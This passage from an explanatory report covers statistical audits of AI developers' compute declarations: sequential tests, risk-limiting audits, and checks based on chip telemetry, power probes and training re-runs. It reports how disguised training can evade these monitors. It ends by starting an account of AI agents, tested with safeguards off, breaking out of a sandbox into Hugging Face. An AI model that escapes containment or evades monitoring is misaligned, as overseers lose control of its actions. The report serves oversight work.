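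Sampling whole racks has the same problem. If the cluster has 400 racks of 50 chips, a job that ran on 13 of them for the whole period would use 1,404,000 chip-hours. A random sample of ten racks would miss all 13 about 72 percent of the time, and the auditor would need 82 racks for 95 percent confidence. The effective sample size is the number of days or racks drawn, and the auditor has to assume the hidden work is arranged in the way that is hardest to find. A developer that expected the auditor to draw days or racks could concentrate its hidden work in a few of them. If the auditor draws individual chip-hours at random, no such arrangement improves the developer's chances of avoiding detection.

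## Stopping early without raising the risk of error

Under the fixed plan, the auditor draws 79 chip-hours and accepts the declaration only if all 79 labels are correct. An honest developer with ordinary record-keeping could often fail this test. If scattered mistakes made 0.5 percent of its labels wrong, far below the 3.74 percent that would matter, the sample would still include at least one wrong label about a third of the time.

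An auditor who finds one error will want to draw more hours to see whether it was bad luck, but will want to stop before finishing a large planned sample if the records look sound. A sequential test allows both, unlike a fixed sample size.

### The risk in a second look

Suppose the developer has hidden just enough computation to reach the EU threshold, so that 3.74 percent of the labels are false. The auditor draws 79 hours and finds one error. A sample of 126 would have allowed one error, so the auditor draws another 47 hours. If the auditor finds a second error, they extend the sample to 167 hours, which would have allowed two errors. If they find a third, they extend it to 206, which would have allowed three.

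| Total draws | Errors allowed | Risk of wrong acceptance if planned from the start | Risk of wrong acceptance by this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 126 | 1 | 4.9% | 7.5% |
| 167 | 2 | 4.9% | 9.2% |
| 206 | 3 | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Using the four sample sizes one after another gives the developer four chances to pass and more than doubles the risk of error, although each size would have been adequate on its own.

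Companies that test changes to their websites have the same problem. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes 10,000 simulated comparisons of two identical versions of a page. When the analyst repeated an ordinary test at regular intervals and stopped at the first significant result, the share of false findings rose toward 100 percent. Methods designed for continuous monitoring kept it below 5 percent. In the simulations in *Always Valid Inference* (2015), repeated testing produced more than twice the intended error rate by 10,000 observations. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, call the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion". They doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on it, since people want to look at data as they arrive. They prefer tests that remain valid however often someone looks.

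### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known test of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s for industrial quality control. It compares two hypotheses after every item and stops when the evidence favours one of them strongly enough.

An audit should test the hypothesis that the records are materially wrong. A statistical test limits the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, so this choice limits the chance of accepting bad records, the mistake a regulator most wants to limit. If the auditor assumed that the records were right unless the sample showed otherwise, a tiny sample would favour the developer. Five draws would miss a 3.74 percent rate of false labels 83 percent of the time, and the records would pass for lack of evidence against them. Slow answers and missing logs would also help the developer. Assuming that the records are wrong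 until the evidence shows otherwise gives the developer a reason to produce that evidence.

Let p be the rate of false labels that would be material, and q the lower rate that the auditor expects from an honest developer. A correct label has probability 1 − q if the records are as good as expected, and 1 − p if they are just bad enough to matter. Finding one therefore multiplies the evidence for good records by (1 − q)/(1 − p). A false label multiplies it by q/p. After n items, of which k are wrong, the likelihood ratio is

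R = ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^(n − k) × (q/p)^k

The auditor starts with R = 1 and accepts the declaration when R reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a 5 percent limit.

In the running example, p is 3.74 percent and q is 0.5 percent. Each correct label multiplies R by 1.034, and 91 in a row bring it to just over 20. Each false label multiplies R by 0.134, which takes about 61 more correct labels to offset. An auditor who finds one error can therefore accept the declaration after 153 items in total, and one who finds two can accept it after 215.

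The threshold of 20 works because R behaves like a fair bet when the records are materially wrong. With exactly 3.74 percent of labels false, the average multiplier is

0.0374 × (0.005/0.0374) + 0.9626 × (0.995/0.9626) = 0.005 + 0.995 = 1

If more labels are false, the average is below 1. Imagine many auditors who each start with $1, bet on these terms, and stop if they reach $20. On average they can't end with more than $1, so at most one in 20 can ever reach $20. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The limit holds throughout the audit, so the auditor can check R after every item or only occasionally, and can stop at any time for any reason.

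A developer that has hidden just enough computation has a 3.1 percent chance of passing at item 91 and about a 1.8 percent chance of passing later. The fixed plan takes almost all of the allowed 5 percent risk of error at item 79, which leaves no room for a second look. The sequential test reserves part of that risk for later looks, so it needs 12 more items when all the labels are correct.

The auditor has to choose q before looking at the results. A poor choice makes the audit longer but doesn't affect the risk limit.

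| Expected error rate (q) | Items needed if all are correct | Extra correct items per error | Average audit if 0.5% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | No number is enough | May never end in acceptance |
| 0.1% | 81 | 98 | about 160 items |
| 0.5% | 91 | 61 | about 132 items |
| 1% | 107 | 47 | about 141 items |

The first row is the fixed plan. If an auditor expects no errors at all, finding one multiplies R by zero, and R stays at zero from then on.

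A fixed sample of 167 items, allowing two errors, would pass an honest developer with a 0.5 percent error rate about 95 percent of the time. The sequential audit would eventually pass the same developer, after about 132 items on average. The saving can be larger in other problems. Ramdas and Wang compare the methods on a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60 percent of the time. To keep both kinds of error at 5 percent, a fixed test needs 280 tosses, while Wald's test needs an average of about 138 if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased.

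Wald's test also has a lower threshold, at which the auditor stops without accepting the records. If this threshold is 1/20, two errors in the first 33 items are enough to reach it. A developer with a true error rate of 0.5 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching it. Stopping early in this way can't increase the risk of accepting bad records.

The allowance for errors is meant for clerical mistakes. If a false label appears to hide a training job, the auditor should investigate the job whatever the value of R, because the job's other hours probably have false labels too.

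### Risk-limiting audits of elections

Election officials have more experience with this kind of audit than financial auditors do. According to *SOBA* (2011), the statistician Philip Stark proposed the first method for a risk-limiting audit in 2008. By 2011 the American Statistical Association and the League of Women Voters had endorsed such audits, California had required a pilot, and Colorado had passed a law calling for them by 2014.

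In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. If they never find it, they count every ballot by hand. The guarantee, as defined in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018), is that if the announced result is wrong, the audit has at most a set chance, such as 5 percent, of stopping before officials have examined all the ballots and corrected the result.

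*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) explains how to treat this as a sequential test. In a race between Alice and Bob, a vote for Alice counts as 1, a vote for Bob as 0 and an invalid ballot as one half. If Alice is the announced winner, the audit tries to reject the hypothesis that the average is one half or less, meaning that she did not win, so the burden of proof is again on the announced result.

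Suppose Alice really received 54 percent of the votes and there were no invalid ballots. Each sampled vote for her multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.54/0.5, or 1.08, and each vote for Bob multiplies it by 0.92. The ratio reaches 20 after about 935 ballots on average, whether 100,000 people voted or ten million.

Close races require far larger samples. With a margin of one percentage point, the same calculation gives about 60,000 ballots. Officials can check far fewer if the counting machine has recorded how it read each ballot, because they can then compare each selected ballot with its record. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) gives a figure of around 1,200 ballots for this kind of audit in Connecticut at a one-point margin. A compute audit resembles this kind, since the auditor compares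 the label on each selected hour with the evidence for it.

Neither kind works without a trustworthy paper trail, because a sample of altered ballots would only confirm the altered result. Fuller and colleagues call the underlying property software independence, meaning that the guarantee must not rely on the machines having counted correctly. Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner use the term "evidence-based election" for a vote in which officials also check that the ballots are complete and have not been tampered with.

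Computing logs are a weaker record than paper ballots. A voter can read a paper ballot before casting it, but nobody outside the developer sees a log entry when the software writes it. Hashing the entry doesn't show whether it was true when it was written.

Officials also need an independent count of the ballots in each batch, known as a ballot manifest. Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in these counts about as large as the winning margin can invalidate the audit. Counting every ballot by hand avoids this, but in their model it takes 95 to 99 percent of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins.

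A less laborious proposal is for officials to weigh or measure the stacks of ballots, which might give each batch's size to within 10 percent. They use these rough figures to check the machine's more precise ones, then count a random sample of batches exactly. Under the model, this would make a ballot-comparison audit about 438 times faster for a California race with a three-point margin.

The equivalent for a compute audit is the number of chips. An error of just over 3 percent in that number could hide the missing hours. An auditor might estimate the chips in each hall from the building's power and cooling equipment, compare the estimates with the developer's inventory, and then count the chips in a random sample of halls. This method would probably be much quicker than counting all 20,000 chips.

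When an election audit fails, officials can count every ballot and find the right winner. That last resort is harder to carry over to compute records, because no auditor could examine 37.6 million chip-hours one by one. If the likelihood ratio never reaches 20, the auditor can refuse to accept the declaration but may not be able to replace it with a correct figure.

### The financial version

Unlike votes, which all count the same, financial transactions differ in size. Some records are also only partly wrong, such as a $20,000 invoice that should have been $10,000. Shekhar and colleagues adapted the election method to handle both. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers funded their research.

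They define the misstated fraction of a transaction as

f = |true value − recorded value| / recorded value

The invoice has a misstated fraction f of 0.5. The audit estimates m*, the average of f over all transactions, weighted by their recorded values. If the books show $3 million and the errors add up to $90,000, m* is 3 percent. Overstatements and understatements both add to m*, so they don't cancel out as they would in a compute total.

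The auditor makes an imaginary series of bets against every possible value of m*. To test whether it could be some value m, the auditor starts with $1 and after each item updates the total W:

new W = old W × (1 + λ(Z − μ))

Z is the misstated fraction of the selected item, adjusted for how likely the item was to be selected. μ is what Z should average if m is correct, given the misstatements already found. λ is the stake, which the auditor sets before examining the item. If m is correct, the bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality W has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore rule out every value of m for which W has reached $20.

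The values that remain form a range, which narrows as the auditor examines more items. Statisticians call this series of ranges a confidence sequence. With 95 percent probability, every range in the series contains the true value. An ordinary confidence interval contains the true value with that probability only if the auditor chose the sample size in advance.

Wald's test is a special case of the betting method. In the running example, a stake of −0.90 against a rate of 3.74 percent gives the same results as before: a correct label multiplies W by 1.034 and a false one multiplies it by 0.134. The betting method can also handle a chip-hour that was half answering customers and half training the model. With f at 0.5, that hour multiplies W by 0.58, and about 16 correct hours offset it, compared with 61 for a fully false label.

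Shekhar and colleagues stop when the range is narrow enough, for example five percentage points wide. A regulator checking a threshold only has to know that the misstatement is below the material level, so it can stop once the whole range lies below that level. An appendix to their paper sketches a test of this kind, but its stopping rule ends the audit early only when the whole range lies above the material level, which would let an auditor reject records early but not accept them early.

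To narrow the range quickly, the auditor should look first where the largest errors are likely to be. Ideally, the auditor would select items in proportion to the dollars misstated in each, but those amounts are unknown, so a practical substitute is to select in proportion to recorded value. Examining items also narrows the range with certainty, because the remaining items can't add more to the misstatement than their combined recorded value.

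Shekhar and colleagues also use predictions, for example from an AI system that has read the invoices. If the auditor knows how accurate the predictions are, for example to within 10 percent, the auditor can use them to guide the selection. If their accuracy is unknown, the auditor still selects by value and uses the predictions only to reduce random variation in the estimate. The method measures during the audit how closely the predictions match the findings, and gives poor predictions little weight. Bad predictions may waste effort, but they don't weaken the 95 percent guarantee.

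The researchers simulated sets of transactions in which either a minority or a majority were on average 10 to 1,000 times larger than the rest, and ran 500 trials of each case. They aimed for a range five percentage points wide at 95 percent confidence. Selecting items by value required markedly fewer checks than giving every item the same chance, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. Without the limits that follow from recorded values, an auditor using equal-chance sampling had to check every item before stopping.

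The researchers also tested the method on records from a dataset of 21,616 house sales in King County, Washington. The prices were real, but they had to invent the errors. They used two sets of predictions, which had correlations of 0.71 and 0.82 with the errors. In samples from populations of 250 sales, selecting by value again did much better than giving every sale an equal chance of selection, and the more accurate predictions saved more work. These results are encouraging, but invented errors that follow a pattern are easier to predict than errors that somebody is trying to hide.

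The method assumes that f is never above 1, but f has no upper limit when a developer understates a computing job. Suppose an auditor samples job records in proportion to declared FLOP, with a tolerable misstatement of 25 percent. If f can't exceed 1, the auditor can bet enough to increase W by 33 percent with each correct record, and 11 correct records are sufficient. If a record might be too low by 21 times its own value, as in the earlier example, the auditor has to bet much less so that W can't become negative. Each correct record then increases W by only 1.2 percent, and the auditor needs about 250 of them. With no upper limit on the error, any bet could make W negative, so the audit can't end early.

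Sampling chip-hours restores the limit, because at most one hour of work can be missing from each chip-hour. The chip's peak speed limits how many FLOP that work could have used.

### Choosing which items to check

Later research has reduced the number of items that auditors need to check. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, of the kind that can determine conservation payments to landowners. The original labels gave a biodiversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts corrected the labels. Some mistakes affect the score much more than others. Labelling cattle as a lion adds a rare species, for example, while confusing two common antelopes may hardly change the score.

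The ATLAS method predicts which labels are likely to be wrong and how much each correction would change the result, then uses these predictions to direct the experts. The researchers compared how many records experts would have to check to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points at 95.5 percent confidence.

| Method | Records checked (median) |
|---|---|
| ATLAS, choosing records by predicted uncertainty | 603 |
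| ATLAS, choosing records at random | 814 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, random choice with predictions | 2,016 |
| An earlier confidence sequence from 2020 | 4,021 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the results better, since ATLAS needed only 814 records even with random selection. Choosing the records cleverly reduced that number by another 211. All these numbers are well above 91 because estimating a rate to within two points is harder than showing that it is below 3.74 percent.

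*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) describes confidence sequences that remain valid when a computer scores every item and uses the scores to choose which ones a person checks. The choice may also depend on all earlier results, but not on the unknown answer for the item being considered. The calculation gives more weight to items that were less likely to be chosen.

For a compute audit, software could flag idle hours with unusually high power use. Suppose it flags 10 percent of the remaining hours and the auditor takes half the sample from them. If all the hidden work is in the flagged hours, the auditor needs 15 draws for a 95 percent chance of finding some of it. But a developer that knows how the software works could put all its hidden work in the other 90 percent, and the auditor would then need 143 draws, compared with 79 under simple random selection. The auditor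 can still guarantee the 95 percent chance by planning for 143 draws. Against a developer that might be hiding something, simple random selection is the safer default unless the flags rely on measurements that the developer can't easily manipulate.

Lin and colleagues treat the experts' corrections as true, though they acknowledge that experts also make mistakes. None of these methods reduces the non-sampling risk from those mistakes.

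### Several developers and several years

A 5 percent risk limit applies to one audit. If a regulator audits ten developers and all ten have hidden just enough computation to matter, the chance of accepting at least one developer's false records is about 40 percent. If only one of the ten has done so, the chance is 5 percent, because only that developer's records can be wrongly accepted.

A regulator may want to keep the risk of any wrong acceptance below 5 percent across all ten audits. The total risk is never more than the sum of the individual risks, a general rule that *Steady Continuous Monitoring is (Just Barely) Impossible for Tests of Unbounded Length* (2024) gives for repeated looks at one test and that also holds for separate audits. The regulator can therefore limit the risk to 0.5 percent for each developer. The likelihood ratio then has to reach 200 instead of 20, which takes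 161 correct items instead of 91, an increase of 77 percent.

The same approach works for audits with no planned end. The regulator could allow a 2.5 percent risk of error in the first year, 1.25 percent in the second, and half the previous year's risk in each later year, and the total would never exceed 5 percent. Each halving raises the number of correct items needed by about 21, so the first audit needs 112 and the fifth needs 196. For most purposes, a 5 percent risk per audit is probably enough, since legal duties apply to each model separately. At that level, a developer that hid computation every year would have at most about a one in 400 chance of passing two audits in a row, if the auditor drew a new sample each time.

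However, the regulator must not let a developer start the audit again after a bad result. If an audit ends with a ratio of 0.1 and a second audit of the same records starts from 1, the developer gets another 5 percent chance of passing in error, and the total risk rises to almost 10 percent. The second audit should continue from 0.1.

Some joint conclusions need no adjustment for the number of tests. Waudby-Smith and colleagues explain that election officials can confirm several results together by testing each at 5 percent and waiting until all have passed. If any result is wrong, the chance that all of them pass is at most 5 percent. A regulator could similarly announce that all ten developers' declarations are sound once every ratio has reached 20. If it instead announces each acceptance as it happens, the risks of wrongly accepting a declaration add up across the developers.

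Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026), in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, note that an audit can confirm a party's majority in India's lower house by showing that it won at least 272 of the 543 seats, without showing that every announced result is correct. In their simulations, testing only this weaker claim reduced the number of ballots checked by a factor of almost 1,000 in the best case.

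Their rule is to multiply the smallest ratios together. To show that at least eight of ten developers' declarations are sound, a regulator would check whether the product of the three lowest ratios is at least 20. If every developer had the same number of remaining hours and the same material rate as in the running example, 31 correct items from each would be enough, for a total of 310 instead of 910. But the regulator would not know which eight were sound, so the result would be more useful for an overall report on the industry than for deciding which duties apply to a particular model.

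Multiplying the ratios from separate audits is safe when each audit draws its own random sample from its own set of records. If two tests use the same sample, the regulator should average their ratios instead, so ratios of 30 and 10 would give 20 rather than 300.

Multiplying one developer's ratios from different years can be misleading. Suppose the ratio is 10 in one year and 4 in the next. The product, 40, is strong evidence against the records being materially wrong in both years, but they could still have been wrong in one. It is better to use last year's result to choose this year's expected error rate, which can shorten the audit without affecting the risk limit.

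## Checking one sampled compute record

Suppose the auditor draws chip 14,302 between 3 and 4 a.m. on day 41, and the developer's list labels that hour "answering customers". To check a bank balance, a financial auditor would write to the bank, which keeps its own records, replies directly to the auditor and gains nothing by helping the company lie. If the chip is in the developer's own data centre, probably nobody outside the company has a record of what it did in that hour, so the auditor has to combine several kinds of evidence instead. A sample of 79 draws is enough only if that evidence exposes every false label in the sample.

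| Evidence | Who controls it | What it can show | Main cost | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Developer | Which job the developer's software assigned to the chip | Almost none | Project names and plans |
| Cloud bill | Cloud provider | How many chips the developer rented, and for how long | Low, because the provider already keeps it | Spending and capacity |
| Chip counters | Whoever runs the machine's software | Whether the chip was probably training a model | No measurable slowdown | Very few |
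| Current probe | Auditor | Whether the chip's work resembled the declared kind | A probe on every chip and access to the building | Possibly the model's design |
| Saved model states | Developer | What the model looked like at one moment | Storage, up to terabytes per state | The model itself |
| Re-running a segment | Auditor, with the developer's data | Whether the recorded work produces the recorded result | Slower training and matching chips | The model and its training data |

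### Scheduler logs and cloud bills

A scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips. Its log shows which job was assigned to chip 14,302 at 3 a.m., who submitted it and when it ended. The log is useful for finding honest mistakes, such as a training job filed under the wrong project. But the developer names its own jobs, and the log doesn't show what the program inside a job did. The auditor can compare the log with records the developer keeps for other reasons. If the chip was processing customer requests, there should be records of those requests from that hour and of who paid for them.

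For rented chips, the cloud provider's role is the closest to the bank's. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare a developer's figures with data that providers already collect for billing and performance monitoring. These data can also suggest the type of work, since a customer that uses tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for a long time is probably training a large model. They are less helpful for checking a single hour, because the provider can confirm that the developer paid for the chip but not what the chip was used for, much as a bank can confirm a payment without knowing what the company bought.

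Erben and colleagues note that the confirmation is weaker evidence if the developer and the cloud provider are closely integrated or the same company. An EU regulator would also have trouble demanding it, because about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. They therefore consider a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for the data as proof of compliance. Bank confirmations also usually need the company's permission, and an auditor would want to know why a developer refused.

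### Counters on the chip

AI chips measure quantities such as their own power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of these measurements to train a program, called a classifier, to distinguish AI training from other work. They took the measurements once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their 1,404 runs included ordinary training, disguised training, text generation and unrelated work such as video rendering. On runs they had held back for testing, the classifier identified 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work.

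The classifier did worse on kinds of disguise it had not encountered before. It detected about 92 percent of such training on average, but only 43 to 87 percent when the designer of the disguise had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised training on several chips at once was easier to detect, at 99.6 percent or more, which is encouraging because large training runs always use many chips.

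These rates hold only if the readings are genuine. On its own machines, the developer controls the software that reads and reports the counters, and that software could report made-up values or replay old ones. A better classifier would not help, because its only input is the reported numbers. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need tamper-resistant hardware to read the counters, signatures to authenticate each reading, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Without these, the readings are like a bank statement that the company prints itself. They are better evidence on rented chips, where the cloud provider can read the counters from a part of the system that the customer doesn't control.

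Even genuine readings can test only some of the labels. In the running example, "answering customers" and "idle or under repair" cover 26.2 million of the 37.6 million remaining hours, or about 70 percent, and signs of training in those hours would contradict the label. But an hour labelled "training other models" will look like training whether the label is true or false, and generating private synthetic data looks much like answering customers.

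### A probe on the power cable

An auditor can bypass the developer's software by measuring the electric current into a chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, text generation and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

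They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned only from the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training for three disguises and 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in current when training updates the model's parameters raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent.

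A newer method can detect AI training without needing examples of it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a program to recordings of declared work and used it to flag everything else. This suits an audit in which the developer has already labelled every hour. The test used 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings from one H200, and the declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows of training, including training disguised in five ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of text-generation windows and 0.1 percent of idle windows.

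Kimpson then ran the program as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared text generation, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a sample of 79 chip-hours would produce about nine false alarms. The rate is very uncertain, because less than half an hour of the declared work was text generation, and seeing no alarms in that time is consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour.

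The method depends on good reference recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time. An auditor can see that something is wrong in that case, but other faults caused silent failures. In one test, idle recordings helped to set the alarm threshold although the program had not learned what idling looks like. The threshold rose so far that the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. The monitor also detected none of one kind of hidden training when about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the threshold contained training.

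The auditor should therefore watch the developer make the reference recordings, and sometimes run a known training job to see whether it sets off the alarm. The recordings should also cover several days, because with a reference from a few minutes on one day, the method flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. Kimpson tested one small model on one chip. A developer that serves dozens of models would need recordings of each kind of work, and it is unclear how well the method would work there.

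The probe must also be in place before the auditor draws the sample. Probes on a few chips that the developer can identify would reveal little about the others, so every chip would need one. At the sampling rate in Kimpson's test, raw recordings of all 43.2 million chip-hours would fill about 62 petabytes. Storing only the 25 summary figures the program uses for each window would take about 3 terabytes. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously. They note that researchers have used physical measurements of chips to recover a model's design and weights, so developers would have good reason to keep raw recordings inside the building.

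### Saved model states

Counters and current readings can show what kind of work a chip did, but not which model it worked on. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early design that would also identify the model. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would store a hash of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and regular saved states. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask for the transcript of the training run that produced each one. They would then re-run parts of the training to check whether the transcript was genuine.

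Shavit's formula for the number of inspections resembles discovery sampling but adds a factor for chips that took part in a run but happened not to store a copy. If a chip stores one copy every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of storing at least one in a month. Suppose the limit is about 10^25 FLOP and a company with 100,000 chips trains a model with twice that. Inspectors would need to check 771 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of catching the run within a month of its end.

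This schedule works for a sample of chips but not for a sample of chip-hours. Only about 0.4 percent of hours would contain a copy, so the auditor in the running example would need about 19,300 draws. An average of one copy per hour would reduce this to 126 draws, but the chips would have to pause far more often.

Saved states also contain the developer's most valuable secret. Under Shavit's design, the developer would at first hand over only hashes of the states, and inspectors would later check the full states on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The design leaves open how inspectors could be sure that a transcript describes the original training run rather than a plausible substitute.

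### Re-running part of the work

Financial auditors sometimes recalculate a figure themselves, and an auditor of compute records can similarly repeat part of a training run. The auditor loads a saved state, feeds in the recorded data, repeats a few steps and compares the result with the developer's record. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested this on fine-tuning runs. In its method, the company doing the training hashes a record of every step and regularly saves the model's full state, and the auditor chooses which steps to check only after the run has ended. The researchers repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them matched exactly.

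In another test, the researchers planted three errors in a run of 100 steps and drew ten steps at random. The check accepted seven and then rejected one that contained a false figure. It took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training itself. It took that long partly because the auditor has to repeat the steps between the last saved state and the selected one. In a much longer run, checking the same number of steps would take a far smaller share of the training time.

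Exact matches require the chips' calculations to be exactly reproducible. Reproducible calculation and record-keeping together made training a 7-billion-parameter model 13 to 50 percent slower. The auditor also needs the same type of chip and the same software as the developer, and sees the model and its training data.

If the calculations are not exactly reproducible, the auditor has to tolerate small differences. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with networks of up to about 500,000 parameters, far smaller than a modern language model. Its method compares a run's reported statistics with those of a reference run and repeats ten random segments of 50 steps. It rejected 4.4 percent of honest runs for an image classifier, partly because that network's calculations vary slightly each time, and none for two other types of network.

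Nguyen and colleagues also tested runs in which 10 percent of the record was invented. Between 31 and 47 percent of these passed, mostly because none of the ten repeated segments fell in the invented part. Repeating 29 segments would reduce the chance of missing the invented part to below 5 percent. The reported statistics were almost no help. Given one invented run and one honest run, the best detector picked out the invented one at most 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

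A successful re-run shows that the recorded steps are consistent with the saved states, but the chip may also have done other work. Xia and colleagues caution that passing their audit does not establish how much computation the company used. For an hour labelled "training other models", the auditor should check that the recorded steps would have filled the hour. The auditor should also check that the saved states form an unbroken chain ending at the other model. Nguyen and colleagues leave this second check to future work, but say that it needs only the hashes.

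About 15 of the 79 draws would fall in hours with that label. If each job ran on 5,000 chips and the auditor re-ran one minute of each, the re-runs would take about 1,250 chip-hours and cost about $2,500 at $2 per chip-hour. Finding 5,000 matching chips would probably be harder than paying for them.

To check hours labelled "answering customers", the auditor could rerun a customer's request. Cankaya proposes hashing network traffic and challenging random parts of it. The operator supplies the selected data to a sealed computing environment in its own building, where each side's computers repeat the calculation and compare results. Only the agreed verdict leaves that environment. For chip 14,302, running the recorded model on the recorded question should produce the recorded answer. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on the system costing less than 10 percent of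 the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The proposal is still a working draft, so an auditor has no measured detection rate to plan with.

### Draws needed when the check misses errors

Let p be the share of hours with false labels, as before, and let s be the share of false labels that the check exposes. Each draw then exposes a false label with probability s × p, and the sample size becomes

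n = ln(risk limit) / ln(1 − s × p)

In the running example, p is 3.74 percent. If the check misses half the false labels, s is 0.5 and the auditor needs 159 draws instead of 79.

| False labels that the check exposes | Draws needed | Risk of wrong acceptance with only 79 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79 | 4.9% |
| 90% | 88 | 6.7% |
| 50% | 159 | 23% |
| 10% | about 800 | 74% |
| 0% | No number is enough | 100% |

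A larger sample can be worthwhile if trustworthy counter readings already exist for every hour, because checking another 80 hours then takes little extra work. Even at a detection rate of 43 percent, the lowest in Rahman and Tajdari's tests of unfamiliar disguises, 185 draws would be enough. But the auditor has to know s for the developer being audited, and that developer may hide its work in a way that no researcher has tested, so the auditor should plan with a low estimate.

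### Resolving false alarms

A check that flags correct labels can cause honest developers to fail the audit. Suppose it wrongly flags 3.06 percent of correct hours, the rate that Rahman and Tajdari found for 30-second windows. If the auditor draws 79 hours and allows no errors, 91 percent of honest developers would fail. With 159 draws, 99 percent would fail, so enlarging the sample to make up for errors the check misses makes this problem worse.

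The auditor could decide in advance to allow some alarms. If the check exposes 98.9 percent of false labels, an auditor who samples 308 hours and allows up to 13 alarms would pass about nine in ten honest developers and keep the risk of wrong acceptance at 5 percent. But this works only if the auditor knows the false-alarm rate. If the rate were actually 1 percent, a developer that had hidden just enough computation would have about a 40 percent chance of passing, because fewer false alarms would leave room for its false labels within the 13 allowed alarms.

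Investigating each alarm is safer. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation. Cankaya warns that cheating becomes easier if the operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but that an agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. Both sides should therefore agree beforehand on the steps for determining whether an alarm was caused by technical error or deliberate deception.

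In a compute audit, the agreed step could be to re-run work from each flagged hour, using records the developer committed to before the draw. If the results match and account for the hour, the auditor clears it. If the developer can't produce the records, the hour counts as falsely labelled, in line with ISA 530. With 159 draws and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, an honest developer would face about five re-runs. Because the first check takes few resources, this approach could use far fewer than re-running work from all 79 hours in the original plan.

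The inquiry can also wrongly clear a false label. If the first check exposes half the false labels and the inquiry clears one in five of those, the two steps together catch only 40 percent of false labels, and the auditor needs 199 draws.

### When a larger sample stops helping

These sample sizes assume that the check misses false labels independently, so that each new draw is another chance to find one. With weak evidence, the misses often share a cause. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a developer's disguise defeats the check every time and a 50 percent chance that it never does. On average, the check still misses half the false labels, but 159 draws leave a 50.1 percent risk of accepting a false declaration, and a million draws would leave 50 percent. Forged counters, faulty reference recordings and a cloud provider owned by the developer can all have this effect, because each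 affects every hour in the sample.

A second kind of evidence helps in both situations. If two checks each independently miss half the false labels, together they expose 75 percent, and the auditor needs 106 draws instead of 159. If each check has a separate 50 percent chance of failing completely, using both cuts the remaining risk from 50 percent to 25 percent, which more draws with a single check could not do. In the running example, re-running a little of the work from each sampled hour would probably help more than another thousand readings from the developer's own software.

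## Deciding what counts as one incident

Incidents, unlike chip-hours, have no fixed size. One break-in can involve hundreds of AI agents, several victims and weeks of activity, and a developer could enter it in its incident register once or many times. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what an AI "incident" is. In October 2026, Matias and Zhang wrote in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no standards for AI incidents existed. As with compute, the auditor needs a rule for what belongs in the register before drawing a sample.

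### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access.

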